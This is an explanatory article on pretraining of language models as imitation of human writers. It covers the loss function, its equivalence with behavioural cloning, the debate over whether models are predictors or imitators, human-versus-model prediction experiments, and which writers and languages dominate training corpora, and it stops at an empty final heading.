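# Language model pretraining as imitation of human writers

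## What is a language model trained to do in pretraining?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers build the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two main phases. In pretraining, the first and largest phase, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, most of them written by people. Post-training, which covers everything after that, turns the model into an assistant. People often describe pretraining as learning to imitate human writers. This description has a precise mathematical basis, but it doesn't distinguish between several meanings of "imitate".

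### Tokens, corpus and base model

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has on the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries (Aboulalaâ, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). The average length of a token depends on the tokenizer and the language. It is 4.63 characters in the Romanian corpus used for *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenizers it compares. Token counts from different laboratories are therefore only loosely comparable.

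Developers train a model on a collection of documents called the corpus. They gather these documents from across the internet and filter out harmful or duplicate material. According to Aboulalaâ, they then usually join the documents into one long stream and cut it into blocks of equal length, say 4,096 tokens. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It produces a base model, which continues documents. For example, the model can extend a news story from its opening or add replies to half a forum thread.

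Post-training consists of fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they don't. Some developers now add a "mid-training" stage between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), for example, trained a model on up to 500 billion further tokens before fine-tuning it.

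The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the basic idea back to Andrei Markov, who modelled language as a chain of random steps, and Claude Shannon, who predicted each character from a table of how often it had followed the characters before it. A modern model uses a neural network instead of the table. The network can apply what it learned from one passage to similar ones, while a table has no entry for a sequence that never occurred in the data.

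### The training loss

At every position in the corpus the model gives a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and the document shows which token came next. The log loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6. The pretraining loss is the average over all $N$ positions:

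$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

Here $x_k$ is the token at position $k$, $x_{<k}$ is the text before it, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The training software takes a small random batch of blocks and calculates how the loss on that batch would change with each parameter. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch.

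The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Minimising the log loss therefore means finding the parameters that make the whole corpus most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation. So although the model predicts one token at a time, training fits it to long stretches of text.

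Software can also use the model's probabilities to produce text, through a process called sampling. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities (which developers often adjust first), appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) points out that the text so far always comes from the corpus during pretraining, but includes the model's own earlier tokens during sampling.

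### What the lowest loss looks like

Take one fixed stretch of text. Let $P(x)$ be the true frequency with which token $x$ follows it, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the model gives to $x$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)$ splits the expected log loss into two parts:

$$-\sum_x P(x)\log Q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(P)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}}_{\text{divergence } D(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

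The entropy of the data measures how unpredictable the text is. Even a perfect model would have this much loss, because writers continue the same text in different ways. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from data to model is the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$ for every token. Training can reduce only the divergence, because the model does not affect the entropy. The loss on whole documents splits in the same way, and Aboulalaâ shows that the total divergence is the sum of the divergences at the individual positions, with each weighted by how often the preceding text occurs.

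Nobody knows the exact entropy of human text, so it is impossible to tell from the loss alone how much a better model could lower it. The $P$ that developers care about is the distribution of text in general, and the corpus is only a sample from it. A model with zero divergence from that sample would reproduce the corpus and give zero probability to any new sentence.

Suppose a text about Australia breaks off just before the name of the capital, and 80% of the writers who produce such a text continue with "Canberra" and 20% with "Sydney". Each name is one token, and nothing earlier in the text indicates which kind of writer wrote it. If the model assigns probability $q$ to "Canberra" and $1-q$ to "Sydney", its expected loss is $-0.8\log q - 0.2\log(1-q)$. The loss is lowest where its slope, $-0.8/q + 0.2/(1-q)$, is zero, which is at $q = 0.8$.

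| Probability on "Canberra" | Expected loss | Entropy of the data | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.929 | 0.500 | 0.429 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.500 | infinite |

A model that always gave the right answer, Canberra, would have the worst loss in the table. The loss depends on how often each answer occurs, not on whether it is true. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability means "typical, not correct".

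Sampling from the best model gives "Canberra" about eight times in ten and "Sydney" about twice. But each writer in the example has one belief about the capital and would give the same answer every time. The model's answer varies from sample to sample because the writers disagree with each other.

The loss also penalizes a model far more for ruling out an answer that writers give than for assigning a little probability to one they don't. Giving "Sydney" zero probability makes the loss infinite, but moving 1% of the probability to "Perth", which none of these writers names, raises the loss by only 0.01 if it is taken from the other two cities in proportion to their probabilities. A model can thus come very close to the optimum and still occasionally produce an answer that nobody gave. Aboulalaâ connects this asymmetry with hallucination, the tendency of models to make fluent false statements.

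### The same formula in imitation learning

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from demonstrations and receives no rewards. Self-driving cars and robot control are among its classic applications. Its simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrations as a prediction problem. The developers of a self-driving car might record camera images together with what a human driver did with the wheel at each moment, and train a network to predict the steering from the image. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the standard loss for this, which stands here beside the loss for pretraining:

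| Behavioural cloning | Pretraining |
|---|---|
| $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ | $-\frac{1}{N}\sum_k \log P_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k})$ |
| $s_k$, the situation | $x_{<k}$, the text so far |
| $a_k$, the demonstrator's action | $x_k$, the next token |
| $\pi_\theta$, the policy: a probability for each action in each situation | $P_\theta$, the language model |
| the world responds with a new situation | the token joins the text |

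The formula for next-token prediction is the same as the one for behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) state this equivalence explicitly in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, and Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat next-token prediction as a special case of behavioural cloning in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

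Pretraining a language model and training a car to drive from demonstrations are both maximum likelihood estimation, even though the car's surroundings respond to its actions and a writer's page does not. In a derivation by Foster and colleagues, the probability of a whole demonstration is a product of factors for the actions and factors for the world's responses. The response factors do not depend on the policy, so they do not affect which policy makes the demonstrations most likely. For text, the response factors all equal one, because appending a token has only one possible result.

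Some researchers explicitly describe language model training as imitation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), from the AI company Anthropic, uses "imitation learning" to mean training with the ordinary language-modelling loss on examples of good behaviour. *Learning to Reason as Action Abstractions with Scalable Mid-Training RL* (2025) describes next-token prediction in mid-training as imitation of an expert.

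The word "expert" can mislead, though. This literature usually uses it for the source of the demonstrations, which Foster and colleagues allow to be any policy, good or bad. The source need not be a person either. In *LM-GRASP*, Mezmaz and Danoy (2026) write out the same pair of losses and call them equivalent, but their model learns to build factory schedules from a search algorithm's demonstrations. In pretraining, the whole text-generating process corresponds to the driver of the car. That process includes everything that shaped the documents: authors, their sources, the events they reported, editors, software, and the selection of some documents over others.

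### Three meanings of "imitate"

A model might imitate writers by producing outputs with the same distribution as theirs (distribution matching), by doing what a given author would do in the same situation (author matching), or by using the same inner process as the author (process matching). In the Canberra example, the 80/20 model achieves perfect distribution matching but fails at author matching for every writer. The example gives no information about process matching. Pretraining is formally identical to behavioural cloning, but this does not establish that a real model does any of the three.

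Distribution matching is closest to what the mathematics guarantees. Rohatgi and colleagues describe imitation learning in these terms. Suppose someone grades outputs from 0 to 1 by a rule the learner never sees. The most the learner's average grade can fall below the demonstrator's under any such rule is the total variation distance between their two distributions, a standard measure of how far apart they are. When graded on geography, the 80/20 model scores 80%, which is the writers' average, although each writer is either always right or always wrong.

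Behavioural cloning is also guaranteed to close the gap as the number of training sequences grows, provided that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly and that the sequences are independent samples. Aboulalaâ notes that the first assumption generally fails for language models, and that blocks from the same article are not independent.

When no setting of the parameters matches the data distribution exactly, errors can build up with the length of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues give cases in which the best available model lies within a squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the data (they use the Hellinger distance, a relative of total variation), but next-token training produces a model whose squared distance is at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2 H$ for texts of $H$ tokens, up to a ceiling. If $\varepsilon^2$ is one in 100,000 and the texts are 1,000 tokens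 long, that is on the order of one in a hundred. These cases were constructed for a proof, and the error may be smaller on ordinary text. In simplified experiments on language generation, Foster and colleagues found that the learner's performance depended little on length, though the result was less clean than in their control tasks. How closely a particular model matches the distribution of human text has to be measured.

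Even a perfect predictor need not match the author of a particular text. The loss compares the model's predictions with how often each continuation would occur among everyone who might have written the text so far, so when that text leaves the author's beliefs open, the best prediction is a blend. Longer texts narrow the range of possible authors. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that accurate prediction requires a model to represent the people in a text. Their example is a passage, completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a post that he secretly wants himself. They argue that continuing such a story requires modeling what Linda and David believe and want, as well as the story's implicit author. This may well be right, but it is a claim about what networks learn when they are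 trained to predict. Evidence for it has to come from trained models, because the loss formula would be the same if they learned something else.

The gap is wider still for process matching. The log loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that occurred, so two systems that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they compute them differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws an analogy to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, even though a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about either.

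The essay also cites work at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the relevant quantities along helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. People aren't aware of doing anything like this when they type, but they aren't aware of what their neurons do either, and Astral Codex Ten mentions research that found comparably strange geometry in the brain cells that track a person's location. The line-break result therefore shows that the training objective reveals little about the mechanism, but it leaves open how far that mechanism differs from a human one. Answering that would require examining the inner workings of both, which is harder to do with brains.

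## Is predicting a text the same as imitating its author?

A much-discussed objection to calling language models imitators comes from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. The post uses "GPT", the name of OpenAI's series of language models, to mean language models in general. It responds to the common argument that a system that learns to imitate human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it.

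### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argues that predicting the next token can take more ability than the writer needed to produce it. He imagines a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. The person who made the list picked the primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right gets the product first and has to find the primes from it. Multiplying 89 by 97 by hand is easy, but recovering the two factors from 8,633 takes much longer. For primes of several hundred digits, no known method can recover the factors in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to manage it either.

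Making things up is another case where writing is easier than predicting. A person asked for random words might say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." This takes no skill, because any answer is acceptable. A predictor given every word but the last, and perhaps all of the speaker's social media posts, would need an astonishingly good model of the speaker to assign "mongo" a probability of 20%. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that any existing model can do this. But a predictor that could do it would also be very good at imitating the speaker, and the imitation wouldn't show that it was only as smart as the speaker.

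He makes the same point about mistakes. Suppose an actress knows a man so well that she can predict which errors he will make in conversation. When she plays him on stage, she makes those errors on purpose. Her lines match his, but playing him hasn't made her more prone to the errors herself. In the previous section's terms, this is author matching without process matching.

Yudkowsky also notes that people work on many texts for hours or days, while a model has to predict each token in a single pass through its layers, which he estimated at roughly 200 sequential steps for GPT-4. For example, a person may need an hour to write a rap battle, but the training loss rewards a model for predicting each token of it in one pass.

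He concludes that predicting text is a different task from being a human, and a harder one. He also concludes that GPTs are "not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors", since it would be surprising if a model came to think the way humans do in order to solve such a task. The examples are good evidence that the tasks differ, but much weaker evidence about what a trained model is, because a model that falls far short of perfect prediction may have reached its current ability using methods quite like a human's.

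### Random numbers and hashes

Two simple cases show how far writing and predicting can come apart. For the first, suppose that many web pages contain the words "my random number is" and then a number from 0000 to 9999, which each writer chose by rolling a ten-sided die four times. Nothing earlier on the page hints at the result. If a model gives number $i$ the probability $q_i$, its expected loss on the number is

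$$-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\ln q_i \;\ge\; \ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.21$$

The two sides are equal only when every $q_i$ is one in ten thousand. The 9.21 is the entropy of the data, and a more intelligent model cannot lower it, because the text holds no information about the dice. Even the best possible predictor names the right number only once in 10,000 attempts. Yet a one-line program that draws numbers uniformly imitates these writers perfectly, because no statistical test could distinguish its numbers from theirs. So a high loss does not show that a model imitates badly. The divergence, which is the part of the loss above the entropy, measures how far a model falls short as an imitator of the whole group.

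Unlike dice, people who pick a number in their heads favor some numbers over others. If 5% of them chose 1234 and the rest spread evenly over the other numbers, the lowest possible loss would fall to about 8.95. A model would have to learn this habit both to reach that loss and to produce a realistic set of numbers. For a population of writers, then, learning to predict is the same as learning to imitate. The two differ when the model has to predict what one particular writer will put down. Yudkowsky's "mongo" is an example, though it differs from a dice roll because an invented word comes from a brain with habits that a well-informed predictor might exploit.

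The second case uses a hash function, which turns any text, called the plaintext, into a string of fixed length. A computer calculates the hash in an instant, but for a good hash function, nobody knows how to recover the plaintext except by trying one candidate after another. Yudkowsky mentions documents that list pairs of hash and plaintext. For each pair, the writer might pick 20 random lowercase letters as the plaintext, run a program to compute the hash, and paste the hash in front of the letters.

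There are $26^{20}$ possible plaintexts, about $2 \times 10^{28}$, and two of them almost never share a hash. When the hash comes first, it therefore determines the plaintext, and a predictor with unlimited computing power would have a loss of zero on the plaintext. A predictor that can't reverse the hash has to spread its probability over all the candidates, which gives a loss of $20 \ln 26 \approx 65.2$. Trying every candidate at a trillion per second would take about 600 million years. When the plaintext comes first, every predictor has a loss of 65.2 on it, and the hash can then be calculated. The pairs have the same entropy in either order, but predicting them well takes far more computation when the hash comes first.

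The order causes the same trouble when a model writes such a list by sampling. The hash comes first, and the model then has to supply a plaintext that fits it. The human writer didn't have this problem because she started from the plaintext. A model could avoid it by choosing one pair in advance and giving nearly all the probability to that pair's hash, but its training loss would then be high, because the real list almost always continues with some other hash. Matching the distribution of the list therefore requires the ability to find a plaintext that fits a given hash, which no author of the list had.

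Yudkowsky contrasts prediction with the training of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce output that a second network can't tell from real data. He considers their task easier because they can choose what to produce. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that completing a *given* text so that it looks human is even harder than predicting it. The hash list illustrates why the given beginning matters, since it is easy to produce some valid pair but hard to complete one that somebody else began.

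### From the task to the model

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied the day after the post appeared. He accepted that nothing in the task of predicting the internet stops a model at human level, but thought Yudkowsky's comparison with "being a human" was confused because it sets perfect performance at one task against ordinary human performance at another. He argued that brains partly work to reduce errors in predicting sensory input, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting all text perfectly. He gave the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider in the search for the Higgs boson, since predicting what such an instrument will show takes a great deal of physics.

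Christiano made a similar objection using a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't broken it, so we learn little about the program from how hard the game is in principle. Similarly, language models are far from the lowest possible loss, so we can infer little about how they work now from the difficulty of reaching it.

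Kulveit emphasizes that both brains and models have limited resources. Under such limits, the most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that causes it. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column gets 26 for 52 − 38, and a model can predict this answer by following the same faulty rule. Kulveit compares predicting random slips to predicting lottery numbers, and a realistic model would not use capacity on them or on "mongo". He expects that such limits could lead a model to think as a person would in some cases and in a very inhuman way in others. The actress is still a good proof that something can predict errors without being prone to them, but not that gradient-based training produces such predictors. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models share the errors they predict.

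Christiano suggested a way to find out how much a model relies on copying. He agreed with Yudkowsky that "predictor" is the best description, and expected models to think in ways very unlike humans. But he asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would say, or *by* predicting what a human would say. One can ask a model to predict the outcome of a news story directly, or to predict a person reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, the model gets some of its ability from reasoning steps it learned from people, and those steps help the model for the same reason they help people. Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. The comparison is clearest on a base model, since post-training often rewards step-by-step reasoning directly.

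Several reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on the forum LessWrong objected to the structure of its argument. One called it a motte-and-bailey, which means advancing a bold claim but defending only a modest one. The bold claim, made in the title and last line, is that GPTs *are* predictors, but the reviewer found that the body of the post argues only that their training task is a prediction task. Another reviewer agreed with the conclusion that prediction keeps rewarding ability past the human level, but thought the argument for it included an invalid step.

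The charge is mostly fair, but Yudkowsky does offer one argument about the inside of a model. Someone making a flint handaxe doesn't predict how the flint will chip by behaving like flint and then working out which piece to be. Similarly, he argues, a strong predictor of people would not consist of a general ability to be any human plus a small component that selects the right one. Identifying the speaker precisely enough to expect "mongo" would be most of the work. Christiano agreed that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" is probably a poor description of what models do, even if much of their ability comes from copying human thinking.

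The word "simulators" in Yudkowsky's last line refers to a view that had spread among AI safety researchers since 2022. It compares a trained model to the laws of physics. The model is a general rule for how text continues, and the characters in the text are like objects that move according to those laws. A student's brain obeys the laws of physics, but a failed exam shows a limit of the student's knowledge, not of those laws. Likewise, a wrong answer from one character doesn't tell us what the same model would produce after a different opening. Supporters are also wary of the word "imitation" because it suggests copying one demonstrator, whereas a model can continue a scene that occurs in no document, between characters nobody had thought of.

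Part of this dispute is about what "GPT" refers to. The network by itself only returns probabilities, so "predictor" is an accurate name for it. Sampling from it repeatedly produces a story that unfolds over time, and "simulator" is a better name for the network and the sampling together. There is also a substantive disagreement, which neither name settles, about whether the network predicts a character by running something like that character's thinking.

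Astral Codex Ten argues more generally that the task a system was trained on doesn't show what kind of system it is. According to a theory in neuroscience called predictive coding, the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. On this account, a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". An adult just does the sum, without predicting a teacher. Predictive coding is still a theory, and the essay calls its parallel with next-token prediction close but not exact. If the theory is broadly right, people are products of prediction too, so the fact that a model learned by prediction doesn't show whether it thinks like a person.

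### Text that nobody composed

The examples so far each had one author who chose the words, but in much of the corpus the next token depends mainly on something other than an author's choices. Yudkowsky credits Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes behind it. The author is only one part of those processes, and sometimes a small one.

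A chemist who fills in a table of results chooses the column headings and the number of decimal places, but the yields come from her experiment. A model therefore needs to know how chemists write to predict the headings, and needs to know chemistry to predict the yields. Similarly, a reporter doesn't control the result of a vote and may have been surprised by it too. The result's position in the article also affects how hard it is to predict, since the numbers further down are easy once the headline has given the result. Tom Shlomi pointed out, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it, so a model has to reason backwards from the outcome to those events.

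*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a post in the newsletter AGI Friday, uses an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that they don't understand. A patient who farms bats comes in with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctor only has to record the fever, but a model has to predict the word "fever" before reading it, so it benefits from any regularity in the disease, including ones no doctor has noticed. The post claims that a good enough model ends up with a theory of the disease. The example doesn't require this, since a model could predict fairly well by learning how often fever follows a cough. But it does show that if the model has to imitate anything here, it is the illness rather than the doctor.

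When a page has many editors, it can be unclear whose next word a model is predicting. One person might write a paragraph of an encyclopedia article, another might insert a sentence into the middle of it years later, and a third might delete the sentence before that one. Two neighbouring sentences may then come from people who never saw each other's work. In such a case, the question of what the author would write next has no answer, but the text still has a next token for the model to predict.

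A program rather than a person writes a web server's log, adding a line for every visit with the time, the visitor's address and the page requested. A model can learn the format by learning what the program does, but the addresses depend on who visits. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which treats language models as predictors, warns that the text they predict may also come from other AI systems, possibly without anyone realising it.

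Even an ordinary sentence by one person depends partly on circumstances outside the text. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) stresses that every utterance in a training corpus came from someone who meant something by it in a particular physical and social setting. In one of its examples, the listener works out from the context that the speaker means "Bring me the stone slab". The paper argues that a system trained on the words alone learns a provably poorer representation of what speakers mean. A model can use any traces the setting leaves in the text, but where there are none, it has to average over the possible settings.

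The difference between predicting a text and imitating its author matters once a model generates text. If it generates a table of experimental results, the numbers may have a realistic size, spread and number of decimals, but they don't come from an experiment. A chemist who filled in her table that way would be committing fraud. The model's table may closely resemble an honest chemist's, but the model hasn't reported any measurements, as the chemist did.

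### People at the model's task

Writing and predicting can also be compared by having people do the model's task. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did this in 1951 to estimate the entropy of English. He had people guess the next letter of a text from the letters before it and keep guessing until they were right. The guess counts preserve the information in the text, because somebody who would make the same guesses in the same order could reconstruct the text from the counts alone. If nearly all the counts are 1, the text contains little that a good reader couldn't predict. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) explains that the counts give a lower and an upper bound on the entropy, and that an exact figure would require the probabilities the guessers implicitly assign to each possible next letter. Some later researchers asked people to put a percentage on each of 27 characters,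 which people found very taxing.

*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, 2025) describes performance at Shannon's game as essentially the training objective of large language models. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) disagrees, on the grounds that a player tries to name the right letter, whereas a language model has to estimate how probable each letter is. The best strategies for these two tasks can differ. In the Canberra example, a player does best by always saying "Canberra", but a model that was always certain of it would have an infinite loss.

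Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested people on both measures in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). In their first experiment, 60 participants worked through random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At each position they guessed the next token and then saw the correct one. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, since seven people spent about five hours making more than 500 guesses each and still scored between 26% and 32%.

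These numbers are consistent with earlier ones that the paper cites. In a 2022 study by Goldstein and colleagues, 50 people together predicted 28% of the words in a podcast transcript, while GPT-2 predicted 36%. In a 1997 study by Owens and colleagues, eight people filled in missing words with the text on both sides visible and got 26% right.

Accuracy ignores most of what a model learns in training, so the second experiment estimated people's log loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. But it is enough to know how likely a person finds each token $x$ *compared with* the right token $y$, because a person's probabilities $h$ add up to one:

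$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

Shlegeris and Roger's team showed 54 people pairs of tokens, one from the real text and one that the small version of GPT-2 had generated. For each pair, participants chose one of eleven probabilities, between 1% and 99%, to indicate which token they thought was real. The researchers used these answers to estimate how likely people found the wrong tokens relative to the right one, and from that the probability people gave the right one. For example, if there are three possible tokens and someone finds one wrong token half as likely as the right one and the other a quarter as likely, they have given the right one a probability of $1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)$, or 57%. The researchers estimated the sum in the denominator for all possible tokens from 1,640 comparisons at 120 places in the text, and found that people were worse than the small GPT-2 at predicting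 the next token.

The accuracy result is more solid than the loss estimate. The loss estimate assumes that everyone has the same probabilities, and it makes people who are bad at expressing confidence as a percentage look like bad predictors. Some participants also found the scoring hard to understand. However, the method tends to underestimate losses, which makes both people and models look better than they are. The accuracy test has a weakness too, since people don't naturally think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models became considerably smaller, though they couldn't tell whether unfamiliar tokens were the reason. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they had wider general knowledge, and that a model can be good at next-token prediction but poor at planning.

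Those same participants could presumably write a better web page than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a person can write coherently by finding one reasonable continuation, but a model has to estimate how likely every plausible continuation is to predict well. Prediction also benefits from details that don't affect whether a text makes sense to a reader, such as how often a rare name occurs. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that people also judge prediction by a few interesting words. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of", a reader cares whether the model predicts "Kenya" next, but the training loss gives just as much weight to predicting "capital" after "the". A small model can therefore predict better than people on average while doing worse on most of the tokens they care about.

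Language models have kept their lead over people at prediction in later work. *Entropy of Ukrainian* assumes that modern models do significantly better than people, though it notes that a training corpus may not represent a whole language. Shannon thought his players stopped gaining much from extra context after about 100 characters. When Scheibner had language models play the game, they could predict a growing share of the characters with certainty as the context got longer, so the plateau may have come partly from Shannon's players rather than from English.

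Beyond a certain point, better prediction also makes models less like human readers. Psychologists use a model's probabilities to estimate how strongly readers expect each word, because people read unexpected words more slowly. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that as models got better at predicting the next word, their probabilities matched the human data more closely at first, then less and less. The paper suggests that this is because models have far better memories than people, both for what they learned in training and for the exact wording of the text so far.

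## Who wrote the text that models are trained on?

The more text a writer contributed to training, the more that writer counts in the model's blended predictions, such as the 80/20 split in the Canberra example. A corpus's mixture of writers is the people who wrote it, weighted this way, and it differs a great deal from humanity as a whole.

### From a person to the training set

Most of what people write is private and never reaches the open web. Some people publish a great deal there, and many publish nothing. Programs called crawlers then download web pages by following links. Many developers start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that reports 2.10 billion pages in its June 2026 crawl.

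The pages a crawler starts from affect which writers it finds. Common Crawl says the starting points for one crawl included the homepages of the top 60 million hosts and domains, plus three million addresses in 130 less-represented languages. A crawler can easily miss a blog that nobody links to. Common Crawl also follows robots.txt, a file in which site owners can tell crawlers to stay away, and tries not to overload servers. It says highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented as a result.

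Filters then remove most of the text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, an English corpus that researchers at Google made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The snapshot's English pages contained 1.4 trillion tokens, and C4 kept 156 billion of them, or 11%. The filters dropped lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages with any word from a list of "bad" words.

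Developers decide how much weight to give each source. They can train on a small, favoured source several times and use only part of a large one. Dodge and colleagues report that OpenAI took 60% of GPT-3's training data from filtered Common Crawl pages, 22% from a collection called WebText2, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from English Wikipedia (rounded figures).

Suppose person $i$ has $t_{is}$ tokens left in source $s$ after filtering, and training passes over that source $r_s$ times. The person's weight in the mixture is then

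$$w_i = \frac{\sum_s r_s\,t_{is}}{\sum_j \sum_s r_s\,t_{js}}$$

The table follows this path with invented numbers for a country of ten million people, nine million of whom publish nothing.

| | Occasional commenters | Bloggers | Encyclopedia and newspaper writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Public tokens per person | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Public tokens in total | 1,000 million | 200 million | 100 million |
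| Share that the crawler reaches | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Share of this that filters keep | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Passes in training | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Tokens in training | 50 million | 50 million | 400 million |
| Share of training | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The commenters wrote 77% of the country's public text but supply only 10% of the training data. A hundred writers supply 80%, so each of them supplies as much as 80,000 commenters. The nine million people who publish nothing are represented only by what others write about them.

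Real corpora are concentrated too, although the available figures are for websites rather than people. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) analyses OpenWebText, an open copy of the corpus used to train GPT-2. OpenAI built the original from web pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In OpenWebText, 75% of the documents come from 1% of the 311,000 domains. The BBC's site alone supplies 116,000 documents, or 1.5%.

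### Languages

*M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in 30 languages, lists each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl's March 2026 crawl and its number of speakers, including second-language speakers. The last column below shows the ratio of the two.

| Language | Share of pages | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages per 100 million speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | over 1,500 | at most 2.7% |
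| German | 5.98% | 135 | 4.4% |
| Japanese | 5.72% | 125 | 4.6% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 4.99% | 1,100 | 0.45% |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 560 | 0.83% |
| French | 4.61% | 310 | 1.5% |
| Polish | 2.04% | 40 | 5.1% |
| Czech | 1.15% | 10 | 11.5% |
| Indonesian | 1.10% | 200 | 0.55% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 370 | 0.18% |
| Tagalog | 0.010% | 80 | 0.01% |

English has by far the most pages, but several European languages have more pages per speaker. Czech has about 65 times as many per speaker as Arabic. Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, has nearly four times as many pages in total as Tagalog, with about 80 million. Russian is not among the 30 languages, but *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it had 6.5% of pages. That is about twice its share of the world's speakers. Hindi had about 0.2%, and all Indian languages together around 1%,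 according to *Chitrakshara* (2026), which drew on older crawls.

A corpus with few pages in a language may still include text by that language's speakers. *M-GATE* attributes Tagalog's tiny share partly to the Philippine internet being mostly in English. A Filipino blogger who writes in English is in the corpus, but her posts don't teach a model how she writes in Tagalog.

These percentages are also rough. They are based on pages rather than tokens, so a one-line page counts as much as a novel. Common Crawl uses an automatic detector to label each page with its main language, and *M-GATE* warns that the detector probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts. Counting whole websites instead of pages gives a different figure. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of sites in August 2026.

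Common Crawl describes English as overrepresented and asks volunteers to submit web addresses in other languages. Vaughan (2025), an engineer there, reported that 67 people had contributed and that the crawler's list of starting points had grown by over 4,700 addresses. Each address can lead to many pages, but this is a small correction to a crawl of two billion pages.

The mix of languages in the training data depends on both the crawl and which languages developers choose to keep. C4 kept only pages that a detector rated at least 99% likely to be English, so it was almost entirely English even though most of the crawl was in other languages.

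### Countries, organisations and topics

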